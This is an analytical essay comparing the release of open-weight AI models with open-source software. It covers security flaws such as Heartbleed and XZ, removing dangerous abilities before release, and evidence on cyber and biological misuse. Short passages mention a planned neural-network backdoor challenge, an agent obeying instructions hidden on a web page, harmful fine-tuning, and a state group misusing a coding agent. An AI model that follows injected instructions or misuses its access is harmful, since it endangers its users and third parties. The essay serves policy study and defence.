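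How much a release helps a rival depends on what models the rival already has. Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open give Chinese developers little, because China has stronger open models of its own. The United States can therefore seek influence by releasing models at that level without helping China much. Publishing the best closed American models, however, would give China several months of progress at once. Even a weaker model could help a country or group that cannot train one itself.

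### Reliance on a foreign model

An American company that runs K3 on its own machines has some of the security of a company that uses foreign open-source code. It can keep its users' data on those machines, and Moonshot cannot switch the model off. A customer who uses K3 through Moonshot's website has neither advantage.

But the company knows less about what it is relying on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious with models whose origins they cannot fully examine, because the models might "phone home" with the organisations' data. A file of weights cannot send anything by itself. The program that runs it could, but engineers can read that program if it is open source. The risk is harder to rule out when the model is an agent with internet access, because its training might have taught it to misuse that access.

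Linux and open-weight models also differ in how their users get updates. The Russian kernel centre can take fixes from Linux every few weeks, and if those stopped, its programmers could write some of their own. A company that relies on K3 mostly has to wait for someone to train a better model. Switching models is usually easier than replacing an operating system, so losing a single model supplier would matter less to the company than losing Google did to Huawei.

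Losing several suppliers at once would be much more serious. Chinese companies build most of the leading open models, and the Chinese government could keep all the successors to those models closed with one decision. American policy could have a similar effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that the November chip rule and American laboratories' measures against distillation threaten methods Chinese developers have long relied on. If those developers fall behind, American companies that build on their models will need another source of good open weights.

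## Inspecting and repairing a released model

A company that runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 may want to know why the model gave a strange answer, or to correct a fault. Engineers do both with open-source code every day. Weights are harder to inspect and repair than code, but the comparison should account for how often people fail to read public code or install its patches.

### A line of code and a matrix of weights

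OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In April 2014 its developers repaired a serious flaw called Heartbleed. OpenSSL lets one computer check that another is still there by sending a short text and its length, which the other computer sends back. A normal request might contain the word "bird" and the length 4. If an attacker sent "bird" with the length 500, OpenSSL returned the word and whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. The repaired version ignores a request if:

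1 + 2 + claimed length + 16 > actual size of the message

The 1 and the 2 are the sizes, in bytes, of the message's type and claimed length, and the 16 is the size of the padding that the standard requires. A programmer can read this line and understand what it prevents.

A row in a matrix of weights might begin 0.021, −0.340, 0.117, with no names or comments to explain the numbers. In a model with 70 billion parameters, one matrix can have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. Someone who read one number a second would need about two years and would learn almost nothing. The model multiplies each weight by a signal from the previous layer and adds up the results, so what a weight does depends on what that signal represents, which depends on millions of other weights.

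People who have the weights can still learn a lot about a model. They can test it on as many questions as they like, including confidential ones. They can also record the signals inside it, look for patterns that correspond to a language or a topic, and strengthen or weaken a pattern to see how the answers change. Customers of a closed model normally see only its answers.

Nobody can yet list all the information a large model contains, or prove that it will never do a particular thing. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often find it hard to predict how their models will behave, and that companies have made little use of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in their products.

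Answering some questions about a model also requires its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study of Ai2's fully open model Olmo. Researchers added new information to the training data and used copies of the model saved during training to observe how it memorised or forgot that information. They could not have done this with the final weights alone.

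Readable code does not guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the change that introduced Heartbleed and missed the flaw, which stayed in released versions for two years. But once someone found it, other programmers could see exactly what was wrong.

### Whether weights count as source code

The Open Source Definition requires programs to be released in the form that programmers prefer to modify, so a compiled program alone does not qualify. People disagree about what that form is for a model.

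In its 2024 definition of open-source AI, the Open Source Initiative decided that it has three parts:

- the weights
- the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the model
- enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system

A developer who publishes only the weights does not meet this definition, even by calling them "open source weights".

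The definition does not require developers to publish all their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the idea that training data are a model's source code. People can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its human-written code, but even a model's creators struggle to repeat its training exactly. Volunteers who helped draft the definition also found the training code more important than the data for modifying a model.

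The initiative also had a practical concern, that a stricter rule would leave open-source AI with only a tiny niche. The developer of a medical model, for example, may be unable to share patients' records but could describe them well enough for a hospital to assemble a similar dataset from its own. Accepting a description is a reasonable compromise for people who want to build a similar model, but it is less useful for tracing a fault, because a similar dataset may not contain the records that caused it.

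Debian, the volunteer project whose version of Linux is the basis of Ubuntu, considered a stricter rule. Its main archive accepts only software that meets its free software guidelines. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), the developer Mo Zhou proposed excluding from this archive any model that came without its original training data or training program. Eight other developers supported putting this to a vote.

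*Draft* (2025), a counter-proposal on Debian's mailing list, instead treats the training data as an intermediate product and complete information about the data as the real source. If rebuilding a model were too expensive, its developer would also have to give people a way to modify it directly.

Readers of the Linux news site LWN had a similar argument. In the comments on *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, mb (2025) sarcastically compared accepting a finished model to accepting a closed-source program. kleptog replied that people can only run a compiled program, but they can study weights and use them to make new models. Some Debian developers also argued that a programmer cut off from the world would be better off with weights than with nothing. Others answered that the same was true of any closed-source program.

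Zhou's rule would have excluded almost every useful model from the main archive, according to Debian's text of the proposal. It could also have affected older software such as gnubg, a backgammon program that Debian already distributed. Gnubg contains neural network weights without source code in Zhou's sense. In *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025) quotes Russ Allbery, a former gnubg maintainer, who admitted he had not thought much about this because the program was older than the excitement over language models.

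Mo Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025 because Debian was not ready to vote and nobody knew how many packages it would affect. Zhou's message *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) also announced a challenge to people who considered weights the preferred form. Zhou planned to hide a backdoor in a small neural network, using only a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and then ask them to remove it by editing the matrices. Debian voted on AI in August 2026, but that *General Resolution* (2026) was about the use of language models in the project, not whether weights are source code.

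Both sides are partly right. A developer who wants to teach a model a new skill usually starts from its weights, even if the training data are available, and nobody works that way with a compiled program. But weights resemble a compiled program when someone wants to know why the model behaves as it does. The data and training code could help them find the examples that taught the model a backdoor. In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative similarly called open weights good but said they limit how far people can modify a model and do not let them study it fully.

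### Three software flaws from discovery to repair

Neel Mehta of Google reported the Heartbleed flaw to OpenSSL's developers on April 1, 2014, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. The developers released a repaired version on April 7, the day the flaw became public. About 17 percent of secure web servers with trusted certificates, or half a million servers, had been vulnerable.

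By May 20, 2014, only 1.5 percent of the 800,000 most popular secure websites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed. Less prominent systems took much longer to fix, and a scan in 2019 still found 91,063 vulnerable devices. An attacker who had already copied a site's secret key could keep impersonating the site even after its owner installed the patch, until the owner also replaced the key. A month after the patch, only 43 percent of the affected sites had new certificates, and some of those reused the old key.

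Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of their activity. In 2013 Log4j's volunteer developers accepted a feature that let a recorded message trigger a request to another computer. If an attacker sent a specially written message to a program that recorded it, the program could download and run the attacker's code.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an investigation for the US government, reports that an engineer at Alibaba notified Log4j's developers of a flaw on November 24, 2021. The developers prepared the repair in public. On December 9 a Chinese security company posted a picture of a working attack, and the developers released the repaired version the next day, earlier than they had planned. The board thought the company might have learned about the flaw from the draft repair, but could not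 confirm it. If so, readable code helped expose the flaw before users could protect themselves. Researchers then found more flaws, and the developers had to release three more versions by December 28.

Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, so organisations had to search for it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

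The figures for 2025 support that expectation. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j almost 300 million times that year from the main public collection of Java components. About 13 percent of those downloads, or 40 million, still contained Log4Shell. Sonatype later raised that figure to 42 million. Because these counts include repeated automatic downloads, far fewer organisations were probably involved.

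XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for two years, gained the maintainer's trust and added a backdoor to the versions released in February and March 2024. On affected systems, the backdoor altered SSH, a program administrators use to log in to computers remotely, so that the holder of a secret key could take control.

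Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and published his findings on March 29. Linux distributors returned to older versions almost immediately. The case is some evidence that outsiders can trace sabotage once they notice something odd, but it is poor evidence that public review prevents sabotage, because Jia Tan had hidden much of the malicious code in compressed test files, where ordinary reviewers were unlikely to see it.

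The security company Binarly released a free scanner for the backdoor within a day. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports that the company later found the backdoor in more than 35 images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made packages of programs and system files, after searching only a small part of the site. Debian left its own affected images online as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The danger was limited because an attacker would need the secret key and could reach only machines running SSH.

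| Flaw | Time in released versions | Report to repair | Faulty copies later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 25 months | 6 days | 91,063 devices in 2019 |
| Log4Shell | About 8 years | 16 days | 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 |
| XZ backdoor | 5 weeks | About a day | More than 35 Docker images in 2025 |

Like published code, released weights can't be recalled, which Anthropic's reply to the open letter gives as a reason why open weights may be riskier than closed models. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can repair it for all users at once, but a company that hosts ordinary software has the same advantage over one that lets people download it.

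### Who is harmed by the flaw

A bigger difference between software and models is who wants the repair. A software bug usually harms the person or organisation running the program, although the cameras that Mirai infected were an exception. When attackers used Heartbleed to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 Canadian taxpayers, the tax agency had to close its website and extend the filing deadline, so it had good reason to install the patch.

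When a model helps an attacker, the victim is someone else, so the attacker has no reason to give up the old version. Suppose a million people run a model and 100 of them use it for attacks. The developer publishes a safer version, and 99 percent of users switch to it. The 10,000 people who keep the old version may include all 100 attackers, and then the danger to others has not fallen at all. If the problem were instead a bug that endangered each user equally, the same switch would remove 99 percent of the danger.

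A safer version can still reduce casual misuse by people who download whatever is newest. Some attackers may also want the new model's greater abilities and then have to deal with its safeguards. Neither effect is as reliable as a website owner's self-interest in patching Heartbleed.

For many other flaws, a new version of a model does work like a patch, because the model's users want the flaw fixed. A hospital wants a model that makes fewer mistakes when summarising patients' notes, and a programmer wants one that writes more secure code. An AI agent that follows instructions a stranger has hidden on a web page endangers its own user, who will want a version that ignores them. The repair is less precise than the single check that stopped Heartbleed, because a new version may also answer thousands of unrelated questions differently. A company that adopts the new version has to test it and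 repeat any fine-tuning of its own.

A biased model can harm the company that uses it, for example if it is bad at understanding a customer's language. But when a model underrates some job applicants, it mainly harms the applicants. The employer may not notice, and may replace the model only if the law or bad publicity gives it a reason to.

### Removing abilities before release

Attackers will not install a safer version of a model, so some developers try to keep dangerous abilities out of the original weights, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities.

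In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks, and the models remained resistant to learning the removed material when retrained on up to 300 million tokens of that kind of text. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering the training data offers less protection when a model can search the web.

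Filtering should work best for specialised knowledge that appears in few documents. But the developer has to recognise those documents among trillions of tokens, and removing too many would make the model less useful to biologists and doctors.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model becomes when it is fine-tuned to do harm. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered some of the training data and then fine-tuned versions of the models for harmful purposes. It reported that even these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. This result covers only the training methods OpenAI tried, and attackers may find better ones after release.

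Modular training is meant to work without a perfect filter. The developer trains the model so that what it learns from dangerous text collects in a separate group of weights, then deletes those weights before release. In Anthropic's July reply, Amodei mentioned recent research on modular training by AE Studio and Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

Researchers working with Anthropic tested a version of this idea in December 2025, using biology as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and then deleted the weights that held most of its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an earlier removal method. The method also worked better than filtering when the researchers had mislabelled some of the text. It is unclear how well it would work for a leading model,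 where dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge. If restoring the knowledge normally takes little training, seven times as much may still be practical.

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a model near the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

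The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which a model also learns from ordinary code. Repairing a flaw like Heartbleed takes much the same understanding of memory and message lengths as exploiting it, and Moonshot could not have removed that understanding without making Kimi a worse programmer.

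## Releasing a tool and releasing a skill

Moonshot's difficulty in removing hacking skills from Kimi reflects how general a model's abilities are. Released software also provides capabilities, since people download programs for what they can do. Critics of release often describe the main difference between software and weights as one between code and a capability, which is too simple. A better way to compare them is by what the recipient still has to supply to finish a task.

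### Skill, time, money and materials

The table compares three tasks before and after a release: writing a program, exploiting a known flaw in a server, and finding and exploiting an unreported flaw. The entries are rough estimates for typical cases.

| Requirement | Compiler | Published attack tool | Capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill before | Programming in the processor's own instructions | Writing exploits | Finding flaws and writing exploits |
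| Skill after | Programming in a simpler language | Running the tool and choosing a target | Directing the model and checking its work |
| Time before | Months | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Time after | Weeks | Minutes or hours | Hours or days |
| Money before | A programmer's wages | An expert's wages | An expert's wages for longer |
| Money after | A programmer's wages for less time | Almost none | Chip rental or hosted access |
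| Materials before | A computer | A computer and an unpatched target | A computer and a target |
| Materials after | The same | The same | The same, plus many chips |

Even a compiler supplies some skill, since most programmers no longer need to learn a processor's instructions, but they still have to know how to write the program. An exploit in Metasploit leaves its user much less to do, though it works only on the flaw it was written for. People can use an AI model on targets its developer never considered. They can also describe an error to the model and ask what to try next, so the model supplies some of the skill needed to use it.

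A biological attack would require a much longer list of materials, including cells, chemicals and laboratory equipment. A downloaded model provides none of these. A release therefore makes the most difference to people who lack only what the model supplies.

### Textbooks, search engines and bug-finders

Textbooks and search engines also supply skill. A student can become a chemist by studying a textbook, but this takes years, and the book cannot examine a failed experiment. People using a search engine don't need to know where to look, and they can find practical instruction, such as a video of someone doing the same procedure.

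Fuzzers, which find bugs automatically, are a harder case for the view that models are unique. A fuzzer runs a program with huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. It can find flaws that nobody knew about, in programs the fuzzer's author never saw. But as Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a crash may give an attacker nothing useful, and an exploit that works in a test may fail against a well-defended target. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for working attacks on iPhones, even though fuzzers had been free for years. Language models can help with more of the work of turning a crash into an attack.

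Models therefore differ from software in degree. They supply more of the skill for more kinds of task, and they can adapt when something goes wrong. This difference can still justify different rules, because skill may be the only thing missing for someone who already has the motive, money and materials.

### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research reduces misuse. Publication can help both attackers and defenders, so the effect depends on which side it helps more.

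How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. How much defenders gain depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where conditions are unusually favourable to disclosure. Attackers often find software flaws independently, so secrecy may not keep a flaw from them for long. Once developers know about a flaw, they can often fix it with a small change to the code and send the patch to millions of machines over the internet. No such patch exists for a new pathogen, and a fake voice exploits people's habits of trust, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often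 helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody should assume the same of publishing AI research.

Attackers may also need less expertise to use released weights than to apply a research paper, because a trained model can do some of the work itself.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate how much an open model adds to a particular risk, and includes the use of AI to find software flaws as an example.

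1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states, with very different resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and needed only one flaw that worked.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, search their own systems for flaws, and pay outsiders to report them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had used an open model to automate this work. They added that the developer of a closed model would struggle to distinguish attackers from defenders, since both look for flaws.
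5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would actually use them.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in this case. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made the images much easier to produce and good defences were lacking. They applied their framework to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

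The fourth step depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an attacker succeeds 5 percent of the time with a search engine, 12 percent with a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail, and 15 percent with a released model. The release raises the success rate by ten percentage points over the search engine but only three over the closed model.

OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with two baselines, its own closed model o3 and existing open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger gpt-oss model did worse than o3 even after harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. This is a reasonable argument for one release, but the next developer can use gpt-oss as its baseline. Bengio and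 colleagues warn about this cumulative risk. If ten successive releases each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5 percent of its previous level, the total increase would be 63 percent.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the strictest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and light measures for those far less capable. This would spare small developers a lot of work. But whether a model can help someone cause an epidemic depends on its own abilities, so it could be dangerous even if it is far behind a rapidly improving frontier.

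### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks still have many of the features that Shevlane and Dafoe considered favourable. Attackers have other ways to break in, so making bugs easier to find does not translate directly into more break-ins. Verizon's 2025 report, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, found that 20 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, 22 percent with misused credentials and 16 percent with deceptive messages.

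Defenders can also fix the bugs that models find. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview model had identified 271 bugs in Firefox 150, and in April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. Mozilla employs staff and has an automated system for testing and releasing fixes. Pesoli and colleagues expect many open-source projects to struggle, because AI can generate bug reports much faster than maintainers can check them.

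The assumption that defenders will have better tools may also be wrong. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the think tank CNAS, lists the rising cost of running frontier AI as one reason the technology may favour attackers. A defender has to search every system it owns for flaws, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in the British and American government tests of July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the tests gave the models a known flaw and measured whether they could develop a complete exploit for it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

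K3's release therefore gave attackers much less than publishing the best American models would have. But the comparison does not measure how much K3 added to the tools attackers already had, including earlier open models. It also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October. Moonshot had reduced that model's hacking skills, but it still scored well above its predecessor on a hacking test, according to The Next Web.

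### Biology

Biology is much less favourable to defenders. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, he adds that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

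An outbreak that starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days would, without countermeasures, pass a million infections in about 66 days. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and producing and distributing enough doses took longer. A model could speed up vaccine design, but much of the remaining delay comes from trials, factories and distribution. Attackers, by contrast, may mainly lack skill, which is what a model supplies best.

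*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND that reached a similar conclusion without focusing on AI. The report identified five differences between biological attack and defence, four of which favoured the attacker.

Amodei also argues that the people most able to start an epidemic are usually the least likely to want to, because they have spent years building a career. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause an epidemic and one person in 10,000 has the skill. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. A model that gave the skill to one person in 100 would raise that number to 10. If Amodei is right that skill and motive rarely go together now, the increase would be even larger.

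Others think motive will remain the main limit. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, points out that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Amodei says the best objection to his view is the gap between what models make possible and what attackers do. Someone violent may lack the patience for months of laboratory work and may fear catching the disease. Amodei still considers this weak protection, because one determined group would be enough.

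Another way to prevent attacks is to control the materials an attacker needs. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied sequences from the 1918 influenza virus. Requiring these companies to screen orders would help even after a model's release, because an attacker would still need the DNA. He supports such a rule but thinks models need safeguards too.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

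The best public evidence on hands-on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

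Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, at 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, though the difference could have been due to chance. Its members also got further through the steps of most tasks. Across all the results, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

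The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into capable virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller but important effect. Only nine people completed the main tasks, and with groups this size, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested beginners working alone, and AI might help a trained biologist or a team more.

The trial used closed models with their filters off, which makes them a fair substitute for open models of similar ability. If open models trail closed models by four to ten months, they reached that level by about spring 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models were within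 five points of the estimated score for human experts. The laboratory trial suggests that such scores greatly overstate what a beginner can achieve with a model's help.

Other evidence is more worrying. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users. The findings may differ partly because they concern different tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that models help a great deal with information but have a low and uncertain effect on the whole process of making a weapon.

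None of this measures how much harm open weights have added. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models but warned against treating this as proof of safety, and models have become much more capable since then.

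### Scarce hardware and the misuse of closed models

Supporters of release reply that few people can run a leading open model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per weight, such a model needs about 3,000 gigabytes of fast memory, or at least 38 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most people lack the expertise to set up those chips to work together.

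But an attacker can rent the chips instead of buying them. Five eight-chip servers would cost about $80 an hour at the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour. Hosting companies also sell access to models they have already set up, although they can monitor or close an account. Scarce hardware therefore limits large operations, such as fraud against millions of people, more than it limits one attacker who needs a model for a few days.

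Microsoft and the other signatories of the open letter also point out that criminals can breach or misuse closed models, and Brookings argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Such misuse weakens any comparison that treats closed models as harmless.

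Anthropic could detect that group and close its accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. Developers of closed models can also add protection outside the model. Amodei says people can get around any model's training, so Anthropic uses a separate program to detect and block answers about biological weapons. For some models, this program accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running them. Someone running an open model can leave such a program out.

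According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. An open-weight developer that gets the same result has fewer options. It can try to remove this ability before release, delay the release or keep the model closed.
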